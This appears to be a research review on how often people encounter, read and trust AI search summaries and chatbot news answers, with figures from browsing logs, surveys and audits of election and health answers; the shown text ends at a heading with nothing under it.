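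Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue is hotly debated, anyone who hears the parties' messages can connect them to her own values. If so, a loud campaign with clearly labelled sides is weak evidence of how people respond to an unlabelled summary on an obscure tax. The measure of reception may also have distorted the comparison, because voters who knew little about politics in general but knew where the parties stood on the United States may have been following this issue unusually closely. Still, Dobrzynska and Blais are right to complain that the theory's predictions depend on how intense and how familiar a message is. Neither term is precisely defined, so a defender can adjust the definitions afterwards to fit almost any result.

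Survey experiments test acceptance more directly, because the researcher shows everyone the message. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, used 20 of them to study how people respond to political information. Participants moved slightly in the direction of the information they received. Different groups responded in similar ways, a finding Coppock later made the central argument of his book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). In de Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues' experiment on marijuana articles, people who preferred the Food Network likewise moved about as far as people who preferred Fox.

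If Coppock is right, inattentive people are harder to reach but no easier to persuade. Automatic delivery would then increase the total effect only by adding readers, and if inattentive people also skipped more of what they were shown, they would be the least affected group.

Groups with similar estimated effects may still differ, because detecting a difference between groups takes far more data than measuring an average effect. Suppose an experiment finds an average effect of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5, which is clearly distinguishable from zero. If the researcher splits the participants into an attentive and an inattentive half, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is 1 point. If the true effect were 2.5 points in the inattentive half and 1.5 in the attentive half, the experiment would probably miss the difference. Coppock's evidence is better than any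 single study's because it pools many experiments, but it is stronger against large differences between groups than against modest ones.

Inattentive people may also forget a message by the following week. Coppock's title includes the word "durable", so forgetting a message may be a smaller problem than skipping it, at least for people who read it properly.

Even a lasting change in what people tell a pollster may have little effect on how they vote. Zaller's 2012 essay cites research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when choosing a candidate. Zaller still thinks the core of his model is sound, but he now thinks his book exaggerated the importance of the opinions it explained.

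A message might also have some influence on people who don't read it carefully. Krugman (1965), a market researcher, argued in *The Impact of Television Advertising* that an advertisement could produce sales by making some attitudes more prominent, without changing them, especially when the buyer was not much involved in the message. In Zaller's terms, the advertisement would move a consideration towards the top of the bucket. A searcher who glances at a summary that begins with the cost of a policy might think of cost first when the subject next comes up. Krugman's argument was about television commercials, so applying it to half-read summaries is a hypothesis, and the effect could disappear as soon as a newer consideration becomes more prominent.

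### Who gets news from chatbots

AI summaries and chatbots probably reach different people. Amy Ross Arguedas, a researcher at Oxford University's Reuters Institute, says in *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026) that getting news from a chatbot "requires proactive steps". Interest in news very strongly predicts who takes those steps.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its international Digital News Report, gives figures for the 10 per cent of respondents who use chatbots for news in a given week:

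| Group | Share who use chatbots for news weekly |
|---|---|
| Youngest age group | 17% |
| Oldest age group | 5% |
| Extremely interested in news | 19% |
| Not very interested in news | 7% |
| Very left-wing | 16% |
| Very right-wing | 15% |

The Reuters Institute explains the high figures at the political extremes partly by people there tending to be more interested in news. Most of these users have other sources too, since only 1 per cent of respondents call AI their main source of news.

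Apart from their youth, these people look much like the news-seekers in the television experiments, which supports applying the selective-exposure discount to experiments on chatbots. The size of the discount is less clear. Young users may have less settled opinions than the typical cable news viewer, and Coppock's evidence suggests that people who seek out a message may be no harder to persuade than others. The survey also asked about news, and a student who asks a chatbot to explain a tax plan for an essay may not count that as news.

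The chatbot figures leave out AI answers in search, so they cannot identify people who see AI summaries but never open a chatbot. This group matters because it could include many inattentive people. It is unclear whether any study has identified them. A survey could ask the same people about both products and their interest in politics, but those who barely notice a summary are unlikely to remember it. Records of what appeared on their screens would be more reliable, provided the researchers also asked about chatbot use on other devices.

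## How many people see and read AI search summaries

In the invented advertisement example, a message appeared in front of 60 per cent of people, and 30 per cent of those read it. Real figures for how many people are shown AI search summaries come from browsing logs, surveys and fixed lists of queries, which measure different things. Logs and surveys can give the share of people who saw at least one summary in a month or a week. A list of queries gives the trigger rate, which is the share of searches that return a summary, and involves no users.

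### What browsing logs record

The most direct evidence about ordinary searching is in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced an AI summary. Over the month, 58 per cent of the adults got at least one summary.

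Some of the panel never used Google, which lowers that figure. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same data and attributes all 91,121 visits to Google's results pages to 647 people. Since 58 per cent of 900 is 522, about four in five of these 647 encountered a summary, ignoring any survey weighting. The 647 loaded a results page about 140 times each on average. If summaries were as common across those visits as across distinct searches, each person encountered around 25 summaries on average in the month, though heavy users probably pull the average up.

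Pew had the web addresses people visited in March, but not what appeared on their screens. It reran their searches in April through a scraping service and used the April results pages as a stand-in for the March ones. Google may have shown a person a summary in March but not in April, or the reverse, so the 58 per cent figure could be too high or too low.

In the logs, people clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 per cent of visits to pages without one.

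Part of this difference could come from the queries. Someone who asks how tall the Eiffel Tower is may not need to open a website, whatever Google puts on the page. Chapekis and colleagues therefore used a regression that controlled for the length of the query, whether it began with a question word and whether it had both a noun and a verb. The regression also allowed for some people clicking more than others. For a short query that was not a question, the odds of clicking a result (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were still about half as high with a summary as without one.

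The link between AI summaries and ending a search session depends more on the query. The estimates imply that the odds of ending the session were 60 to 80 per cent higher with a summary when the query was not a question, but only 20 to 30 per cent higher when it was. People who ask Google a question often leave straight afterwards even without a summary.

Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim because nobody assigned the summaries at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026) have since done so in a field experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, and found that summaries reduce clicks. The mismatch between March and April probably makes the gap in the logs too small. It put some visits from each group in the other, which makes the two groups look more alike unless the errors were related to clicking.

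### What people remember seeing

For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), the polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025. Across the six, 54 per cent said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week, and 19 per cent didn't know. The share who said they had seen one was 70 per cent in Argentina, 64 in Britain, 61 in the United States and 29 in France.

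Google had not launched AI Overviews in France at the time, so the French figure helps test how accurately people remember what they saw. Some of the 29 per cent may have used another search engine that gives AI answers. Others may have mistaken an ordinary featured snippet for AI, and if that mistake is common, the figures for the other countries are too high as well. But some of the people who didn't know whether they had seen a summary must have seen one without recognising it, which lowers the figures.

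The American survey result is also higher than the logs would suggest. In the survey, 61 per cent of Americans remembered seeing a summary in the past week, while Pew found that 58 per cent had seen one in a month, although a weekly figure should be lower than a monthly one. The survey came a few months later and covered every search engine and device, whereas Pew counted only Google searches on tracked devices. Faulty memory could explain some of the rest of the difference.

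Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports a larger American survey, which used a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. In August 2025, 65 per cent of 5,153 adults said they came across AI summaries at least sometimes, including 45 per cent who did so often or extremely often. Another 13 per cent weren't sure. Among adults under 30, 62 per cent said they saw summaries often, compared with 23 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

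Google doesn't ask a searcher's age before showing a summary, so the 39-point gap between age groups needs another explanation. Younger people may search more, or phrase more of their searches as questions. They may also be better at recognising AI text. If so, the true gap is smaller, because surveys undercount older people who read summaries without realising AI wrote them.

About half of the people who notice summaries trust them. The Reuters Institute found that 50 per cent of people who had seen AI answers trusted them. In Pew's survey, 53 per cent had at least some trust in the summaries, but only 6 per cent trusted them a lot, and 46 per cent had little or no trust. Republicans and Democrats gave nearly the same answers, while richer people trusted the summaries somewhat more than poorer people did.

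Many respondents told the Reuters Institute that they checked AI answers against other sources, especially on health and politics. A third of those who had seen AI answers said they always or often clicked through to the links. The Reuters Institute describes its clicking results as broadly in line with web-tracking data, but they seem too high for that. If that third clicked on only half the summaries they saw, and nobody else ever clicked, people would click a cited source on about one in six visits with a summary. In the American logs, they did so on one in a hundred. Some respondents may have been thinking of the ordinary results, but people clicked those on only 8 per cent of visits with a summary.

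People who trusted AI answers were more likely to say they clicked through (46 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of those who distrusted them). The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to find out more rather than to check the answer, though people who click may also come to trust the answers because the sources support them. Neither explanation has much support, because what people say about clicking matches the logs poorly.

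### The same queries a year apart

More people may report seeing summaries because Google is showing more of them, or because people are asking longer questions, which are more likely to trigger one. To separate these explanations, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 11,372 queries in October and November 2024 and again in August and September 2025. The queries came from collections of real searches, and two-thirds were questions. In the United States, the share of queries that triggered a summary rose from 42 to 67 per cent. Because the queries were the same both times, a change in what people searched for could not have caused the increase.

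Google showed AI search summaries in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 by late 2025, when Aral and colleagues extended the test to the rest of the world. France, Turkey, China and Cuba still had none.

The most striking change was for queries that mentioned Covid, where the share returning a summary rose from about 1 per cent in 2024 to 66 per cent in 2025. There were only 74 such queries, so this was a rise from about one query to about 49. The exact percentages are unreliable with so few queries, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large rise. Only half of the Covid summaries included references, compared with 92 per cent of summaries on other subjects.

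Aral and colleagues attribute the jump to politics. They suggest that Google avoided showing AI answers about Covid because Joe Biden's White House had pressed technology companies to curb misinformation about it. In January 2025, on the first day of his second term, Donald Trump signed an executive order condemning such government pressure as censorship. Aral and colleagues write that exposure to AI answers about Covid then rose "almost overnight".

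Their data can't show that Google made the change "overnight". They have only two measurements, one from before the order and one from about seven months after it, so Google could have made the change at any time in the almost ten months between them.

Google probably changed something specific to Covid. In 2024, 51 per cent of health queries returned a summary but only 1 per cent of Covid queries did, which looks like a deliberate exclusion. Summaries became more common in every category by 2025, but the rate for health queries rose by less than half, and the rate for shopping queries, which started at 5 per cent, only tripled. The Covid rate rose more than fiftyfold, which a general expansion would not have produced.

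The motive is much less certain. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) quotes Google's stated policy of holding back summaries on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics". By 2025, Covid was evolving much more slowly, and Google may also have had more confidence in its newer models. Either would be enough to explain the change without Trump. The paper also found that political queries still triggered summaries less often than average in spring 2026. This counts slightly against the idea that Google had simply become less cautious about controversy, although politics carries its own risks.

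The legal part of the argument is weak too. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court ruled that the people and states suing the government lacked standing, and did not decide whether the pressure on platforms was lawful. Aral and colleagues are wrong to write that the Court largely upheld the president's right to set such a policy. The political explanation fits the dates, but so would almost any other event between the two measurements. Running the Covid queries every week would have shown when the change happened and ruled out some of the alternatives.

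### Which sources the summaries cite

Aral and colleagues also compared the sites cited in summaries with those in the ordinary results. The summaries cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones. They also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. These differences were statistically significant, but with 2.8 million results in the data, even trivial differences would be significant.

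The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores news sites and other publishers, and they covered only about a fifth of the sites in each group. Aral and colleagues also combined medium and low credibility into one "low" category.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite for credibility. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in summaries averaged 0.73, while those on the first page of results averaged 0.61. The cited sites scored higher in all 19 subject categories. The ratings covered 60 per cent of the links in summaries and 49 per cent of the others. This evidence is better than the other study's, but it isn't conclusive. Five websites supplied 47 per cent of first-page links, so the lower average may depend heavily on how the index scores those few sites. The two teams also used different queries, and Google may have improved its choice of sources between 2025 and 2026.

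Xu and colleagues did not test political leaning, so the finding is based on the fifth of sites with ratings. The centrist group included both sources rated "pro-science" and those rated least biased. If a summary cited a research institute where the ordinary results listed a left-of-centre newspaper, that would therefore count as a move to the centre. Pew found a similar difference, with government sites making up 6 per cent of the sources in summaries and 2 per cent of those in ordinary results. Such substitutions would not explain the increase in right-leaning sources. A site's leaning is also a poor guide to what a summary takes from it, because a summary can cite a partisan newspaper for a neutral fact such as an election date.

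### Why the trigger rates disagree

| Study | Queries | Date | Trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues, United States | Fixed list, two-thirds questions | October–November 2024 | 42% |
| Pew Research Center | Searches by an American panel | March 2025, repeated in April | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues, United States | The same fixed list | August–September 2025 | 67% |
| Xu and colleagues | Trending American searches, half about sport | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |

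Most of the variation in the table probably comes from differences in the queries studied, rather than from changes Google made over time. Xu and colleagues took 55,393 queries from Google's public list of trending searches, which includes many sports teams and celebrities. Questions triggered a summary 64.7 per cent of the time and other queries only 9.5 per cent, but fewer than 8 per cent of the queries were questions. If two-thirds had been questions, as in Aral and colleagues' list, and the rate for each type had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 46 per cent instead of 13.7.

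The remaining gap is also partly due to the length of searches. Two-word queries, the most common length among the trending searches, triggered a summary only 3.4 per cent of the time. Pew found a similar pattern, with summaries appearing for 8 per cent of searches of one or two words and 53 per cent of those of ten or more. Someone who types "knee pain" is therefore less likely to see a summary than someone who types a full question, even if both want to know the same thing.

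Pew counted each different search once to get its figure of 18 per cent, however often people made it. When Xu and colleagues removed repeated searches from their data, the share that brought up a summary rose from 13.7 to 16 per cent. If the searches people repeat most are ones like "facebook", which rarely bring up a summary, then summaries appeared on fewer than 18 per cent of all the searches Pew's panel made.

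The share of searches that return an AI summary can change from one day to the next, and it varies even more by country. On 2 April 2026, when NASA launched the Artemis II moon mission, 32 per cent of Xu and colleagues' queries returned a summary. Aral and colleagues found rates of 55 to 70 per cent in most countries that had summaries in 2025, but only 7 per cent in Iceland, although almost everyone there is online.

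None of these studies compared how often summaries appear on phones and on computers, so the effect of the device is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues' software imitated a Mac with no search history, so their results may not match what a regular user sees on a phone. The layout does differ, as Chapekis and colleagues note. A computer shows up to three sources beside the summary, while a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more".

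The panel's 18 per cent is the closest of these figures to what ordinary Americans encountered, because it is based on searches people made for their own reasons. The figure is old, though, and the same panel would probably see more summaries today, since Aral and colleagues' results suggest that Google was expanding them quickly around the time of those searches.

### Google's figures and the people who choose a chatbot

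Google's own numbers are much larger. According to Xu and colleagues, the company reported in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than 2 billion users. A year later, Pichai told investors that AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users, but he gave no new figure for AI Overviews. He also said AI features in Search were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week.

These are company claims that outsiders can't check. A count of users doesn't show how often each person sees a summary, and readers can't calculate a click rate from billions of clicks without knowing how many summaries Google showed. The AI Mode figure also includes both people who opened it on purpose and people who ended up there from a summary.

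Fewer people choose to use AI than see it in search summaries, at least for news. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, the share of respondents who used chatbots for news weekly rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026. Press Gazette (2026) reports that the share stayed at 6 per cent in the United States and 4 per cent in Britain.

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 34 per cent of people in the same six countries had used a generative AI system in the past week, for any purpose. AI search answers reached 54 per cent, about one and a half times as many as used AI tools they opened themselves. Comparing the 54 per cent with the 10 per cent figure would exaggerate the difference, because the 10 per cent figure covers only news.

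The gap could be even narrower for news alone. The Reuters Institute says Google turns off AI Overviews for some news searches, particularly on breaking stories, and shows a row of articles instead. Searches for the background to a story can still bring up a summary. A Pew poll covered in Mediaite's *Overhyped?* found that 1 per cent of Americans turn first to a chatbot for breaking news. Neither search summaries nor chatbots seem to deliver much AI-written news in the first hours of a crisis.

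Putting AI inside an existing product seems to change who uses it. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 47 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 had used ChatGPT in the past week, compared with 9 per cent of those aged 55 and over. Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI, which are built into products that people of all ages already have, showed no real age gap. They also had far fewer users, so the lack of a gap may be partly because few young people had started using them.

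Roughly 11 to 51 per cent of American adults read AI search summaries but don't use chatbots, judging by a February 2026 survey. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of search results, 30 per cent said they didn't and 10 per cent weren't sure. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults in the same survey used chatbots. The lower limit assumes that every chatbot user also reads summaries, and the upper limit assumes that the two groups overlap as little as possible.

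### From appearing on the screen to being read

Researchers call a search zero-click when the user opens none of the results. On Pew's figures, about 85 per cent of visits to pages without an AI summary ended this way, so a zero-click search doesn't prove that a summary gave the user what they needed. On pages with a summary, the figure was about 91 per cent, counting clicks on cited sources as clicks.

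If summaries caused the whole difference, they replaced a click on about 6 visits in 100. On the other 85 or so visits without a click, the person might have read the whole summary, found the answer in the text under a link, thought of a better query or been interrupted, and the data don't show which. Definitions also vary, since the traffic-analysis company Similarweb, which Aral and colleagues cite, puts the typical zero-click rate at 80 per cent with a summary and 60 per cent without.

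A click doesn't prove that someone skipped the summary, either. She may have read it first and wanted more.

Eye-tracking comes closer to measuring reading. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 people looked on imitations of Google's results page in a Melbourne laboratory in late 2025. Each person did ten searches on everyday subjects, such as how much the average American gives to charity. An AI summary always appeared above the ordinary links. Participants still scanned the links much as people did in older studies, but engaged significantly more with the summary.

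The experiment is good evidence that people look at a summary when it comes first, but it doesn't show that they look because AI wrote it. Every page in the experiment had the summary at the top, and searchers have long paid most attention to the top left of a results page, even when the content there was irrelevant. This hardly matters for estimating exposure, since Google also puts the summary at the top.

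The amount of attention measured in the experiment is harder to generalize to daily life. Participants had no time limit, knew that a device was tracking their eyes, and had little reason to do anything else. In pilot sessions, Allawati and colleagues noticed that people took longer when the researcher stayed in the room, so they had her leave. Most participants were under 29, and 26 of the 36 had a master's degree or a doctorate. The experiment also left out health and politics, where a misleading summary might matter most.

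The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* reports on another usability test, in which people clicked links inside the summary 7.4 per cent of the time on computers and 19 per cent on phones. Pew found a rate of 1 per cent among people searching for their own purposes. The two studies may have counted clicks differently, but people who know they are being studied probably search more carefully.

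Researchers can record cursor movements outside a laboratory, and for far more people than a laboratory study could include. Search Engine Journal's *846,000 Google Searches Reveal How AI Overviews Are Changing User Behavior* used anonymous data on American search sessions from February and March 2026 to track where cursors went, how far people scrolled and whether they turned back. Its author concludes that summaries change how long people stay on the results page and what they do there. The cursor is a reasonable guide to where someone is looking when they move down a page with a mouse, but people can also leave it on a summary while reading something else, and phones have no cursor.

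The median AI summary in Pew's logs was 67 words long, which most adults can read in less than 20 seconds. Someone who looks at it for three seconds before moving on to the links has probably taken in the first sentence.

Surveys give more direct evidence of reading. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of respondents, and 72 per cent of adults under 30, said they ever read the summaries. Because the wording was "ever read", these figures may include people who have read only one or two.

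Morning Consult (2025), another American polling company, asked about a typical search, which is more useful for estimating a reading rate. Ten per cent said they relied only on the AI summary, 18 per cent said they usually did but sometimes scrolled further, and 31 per cent said they used the summary about as often as they scrolled down to the results. A rough estimate of the average reading rate is 39 per cent, assuming these groups read 100, 75 and 50 per cent of the summaries they see and everyone else reads none. This is somewhat above the 30 per cent in the invented example.

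The weights are guesses, and people's answers about what they read may be no more reliable than their answers about what they click. If people overstate their reading by a factor of four, which is small compared with the gap between claimed and recorded clicks, the true rate is about 10 per cent. That is just below the 11 per cent needed for the unchosen channel to have more effect than the chosen one in the invented example.

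## Audits of election and health answers

An AI search summary may give its reader a correct answer, a mistake or one side of an argument. Researchers estimate how often each happens by running audits, in which they score a product's answers to a list of queries. Lurie and Mulligan (2021), in *Searching for Representation*, trace the method to a 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues for detecting discrimination on online platforms. Later audits found limited evidence that search engines were politically biased, although one found that featured snippets made results pages more partisan.

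Many recent audits test chatbots, which people choose to ask, and find high error rates. But Google's search summaries and its Gemini chatbot differ in when they answer and how they use web pages, so the error rate of one is a poor guide to that of the other.

### Choosing the queries and running them

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, audited Google's answers to questions about pregnancy and baby care. They started with 10.4 million Bing queries and kept those that mentioned babies or pregnancy and had at least three words, because shorter queries such as "baby teeth" are often too vague to score. They then used a language model to remove searches about animals and celebrities. They drew 1,037 full questions from the remaining 9,516 queries, aiming for similar numbers of each type, such as "when" and "how to" questions.

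They also took 157 yes-or-no questions and wrote a neutral, a positive and a negative version of each, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" These versions brought the total to 1,508 queries and let the team test whether negative wording leads to a more worrying answer.

The list reproduces people's wording but doesn't show how often they ask each kind of question. Xu and colleagues used trending queries, which are closer to what people are currently searching for, but only 278 of their 55,393 queries were about health.

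On 8 and 9 April 2025, Hu and colleagues' software typed the questions into Chrome from a New York internet address without logging in, so that no account history affected the results. The team also tried five locations and found no significant differences. Location matters more for election questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit of six AI models, points out that American voting rules differ between states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. An answer can therefore be right for one voter and wrong for another a few miles away. Auditors also have to decide whether to test on a phone, a computer or both, because the same summary can look different on each.

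Running each query once doesn't show how answers change over time. Summaries come and go, and a model may word its answer differently the next time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their audit, which can't distinguish a bad answer that lasted an hour from one that stayed up for a year. Some teams run far more searches. The watchdog AlgorithmWatch CH and the University of Zurich analysed more than 170,000 automated queries during the campaign for a Swiss referendum on capping the population at ten million, according to Swissinfo's *How Google’s AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy*.

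### Scoring the answers

Auditors can score an answer in several ways, and a product can do well on one score while failing another.

| Score | What the auditor checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether each claim is true, judged against an official source or by an expert | True answers that leave out something important |
| Sourcing | Whether the cited pages are reliable and support the claims | Errors in the cited pages themselves |
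| Slant | Whether the answer favours one side | Slants that the auditor shares |
| Refusal | How often the product declines to answer | Whether declining was the better choice |

Human coders' scores are of little use unless the coders largely agree. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Hu and colleagues' coders reached 0.98 on whether an answer was relevant but 0.74 on whether two answers contradicted each other, so the figures on contradictions depend more on the coders' judgement.

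Slant is the hardest to score because people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Researchers can instead vary the wording of a query and check whether the answer's slant changes too. For a week in January 2026, researchers at the ADM+S Centre collected Google's results for searches that a believer in a conspiracy theory might type, and for ordinary searches on the same subject. One subject was chemtrails, the belief that aircraft secretly spray chemicals.

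### Whether the cited pages support the claims

Checking a summary against its own sources is easier than checking it against the truth, and software can do it on a large scale. Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split 7,491 AI Overviews from March and April 2026 into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its summary cited. The pages supported 89 per cent of the claims, did not mention 7 per cent, contradicted 2.7 per cent and disagreed among themselves about 1.4 per cent. In one contradiction, a summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described only a loop around it. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

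The summaries averaged about 13 claims each, including 1.4 that their sources didn't support. There was about one outright contradiction for every three summaries.

Some of the unsupported claims may still be true. Xu and colleagues left out videos and social media posts, so they could have counted claims taken from YouTube, the site the summaries cited most, as unsupported. A false claim also counts as supported if Google copied it correctly from an inaccurate page.

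Google says AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM [large language model] experiences might". These results partly support that claim. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of models with web access in which 50 to 90 per cent of statements lacked full support from their sources. That evaluation used different questions and may have applied a stricter standard, so the true gap between AI Overviews and those models could be smaller.

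Summaries that cited better websites were hardly any better supported by their sources (the correlation was 0.045, where 0 means no relationship). Xu and colleagues also found no clear relationship between how often Google showed summaries on a subject and how well the sources supported them. So although Google shows summaries on politics less often, the ones it does show are not necessarily better than the rest.

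### Political searches on Google

ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) describes an audit by Shir Weinbrand, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology. She analysed more than 17,000 Google results pages from computers and phones in Australia between April and June 2025, which included the federal election. Her searches covered political issues, politicians, elections and political news. Nearly half returned an AI summary, even though Google had said it did not show these summaries on news queries.

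A year later, only 7.5 per cent of Xu and colleagues' political queries in the United States returned a summary. Google may have become more cautious, or may treat the two countries differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the use of trending searches, most only a few words long. Neither team sampled voters' own searches, so the figures don't measure how often voters see summaries when they search about politics.

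In Weinbrand's audit, searches about political issues produced longer and more structured summaries than searches about political news and process. The issue summaries often had no prominent links beside the text. Weinbrand suggests that Google may have deliberately treated current events more carefully than long-running topics. Someone looking up a tax plan would get one of the fuller AI answers, possibly before forming an opinion, with little to show where each part came from.

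Google displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search" for some searches, most often those about political figures and sensitive topics. Weinbrand objects that users can't tell from the wording whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or chose not to answer.

The pregnancy audit suggests a reason. In 157 cases, Hu and colleagues found that Google had put a summary in the page's code but kept it hidden, sometimes behind the same message. The hidden summaries often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. About 16 per cent had little relevance to the question, compared with 1 per cent of the visible ones, and they agreed with the featured snippet less than half as often as the visible ones did. So in at least some refusals, Google withholds an answer it has already generated, and in this audit the withheld answers were worse. Counting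 every refusal as a failure would penalise Google even when it had withheld a poor answer. The same may not be true of searches about Australian politicians.

Weinbrand's audit recorded when summaries appeared and how they looked, so it can't show whether they were accurate or slanted. *Google AI Overviews on Elections Found Inconsistent, Narrow* (2026), a news briefing from the consultancy Renascence, describes an audit by the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch that comes closer to testing this. AlgorithmWatch used data-access rights under the European Union's Digital Services Act to run 4,480 election-related searches. Summaries appeared for some queries but not for similar ones. They relied on a narrow range of sources, prominently YouTube, and sometimes favoured one position on a disputed question.

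The briefing doesn't give the number of slanted summaries or which way they leaned, and an estimate of their effect on voters would need both. As an example of a simpler mistake, AlgorithmWatch cites a summary that still named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office.

According to Renascence, Google has not clarified whether its earlier limits on election summaries still apply. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, announced that the company was highlighting official resources and adding interactive tools across Search, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google therefore seems to be using its AI features to guide voters, at least on practical questions such as where to vote, while still withholding summaries on some political subjects.

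### Chatbots on elections and news

Several organisations have audited chatbots. *AP warns* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), reported on how chatbots performed as voting advisers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists grade answers about the news. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked them about politics, health care and foreign affairs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* tested chatbots on practical questions, such as how to register to vote and who is standing.

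| Audit | Products | Sample | What the auditors scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, October 2025 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Grok | Simulated Dutch voters | Which party the chatbot put first | The same two parties in over 56% of cases |
| EBU and BBC, June–July 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | More than 3,000 answers in 14 languages | Significant problems of any kind | 45% of answers |
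| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | More than 3,100 questions | Accuracy, bias and choice of sources | Election answers: 36% had a factual error, 90% failed on something |
| States United, autumn 2025 to winter 2026 | ChatGPT, "Google AI" | Nearly 1,000 answers | Accuracy, completeness, links to official websites | Official state website in less than half of answers |

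The Dutch test is the clearest measurement of slant. Particle.news' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots after tests show skew* reports that the regulator built its simulated voters from the parties' own positions. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put the far-right PVV first in 30 per cent of cases and the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25 per cent. One chatbot put one of these two first more than 80 per cent of the time.

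Torre News' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* compares the 56 per cent with opinion polls, which gave the two parties just over a third of the vote. Polls are the wrong comparison, because a good adviser would match each voter to the closest party however popular it was. If the authority had spread its simulated voters evenly over the 15 parties in parliament, those two should have come first about 13 per cent of the time. The more telling result is that the chatbots almost never suggested some parties, including the centre-right CDA, even to simulated voters whose views exactly matched those parties' positions. The authority blamed the way the systems work and did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias.

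A test of chatbot advice in Germany had a milder result. Fratzscher's *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* reports that most chatbots gave well-founded and balanced policy recommendations. Only SuperGrok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, recommended the far-right AfD. Slant may therefore depend on the product and on what a user asks it to do.

The broadcasters' 45 per cent includes answers with serious sourcing problems as well as inaccurate ones. According to The Sofia Globe's *Study*, 20 per cent of answers had major accuracy problems, and 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or misleading attribution. Gemini raised the total, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 per cent in an earlier BBC study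 to a comparable 37 per cent. The graders were journalists at public broadcasters. They knew the news well, but their employers compete with chatbots for an audience, so it would be useful to have someone else regrade a sample.

Forum AI found factual errors in 36 per cent of election answers, while CyberScoop reports that States United found none when it retested in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from the questions asked. A registration deadline has one correct answer, which the state publishes, whereas a question about a candidate's record gives a chatbot many more chances to make an error.

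Accurate answers were often incomplete. When ChatGPT listed the candidates in primaries for governor, it left names out 88.9 per cent of the time. If it tends to leave out less famous candidates, its answers could favour the front-runners even when every statement in them is true. Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

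Little of this applies to search summaries. Google does not show them for some breaking news, so many of the questions that chatbots got wrong might never have produced one. The label "Google AI" in States United's audit could refer to a summary, AI Mode or the Gemini chatbot, so it is hard to tell whether the results under that label are evidence about chosen or unchosen exposure.

### Health searches on Google

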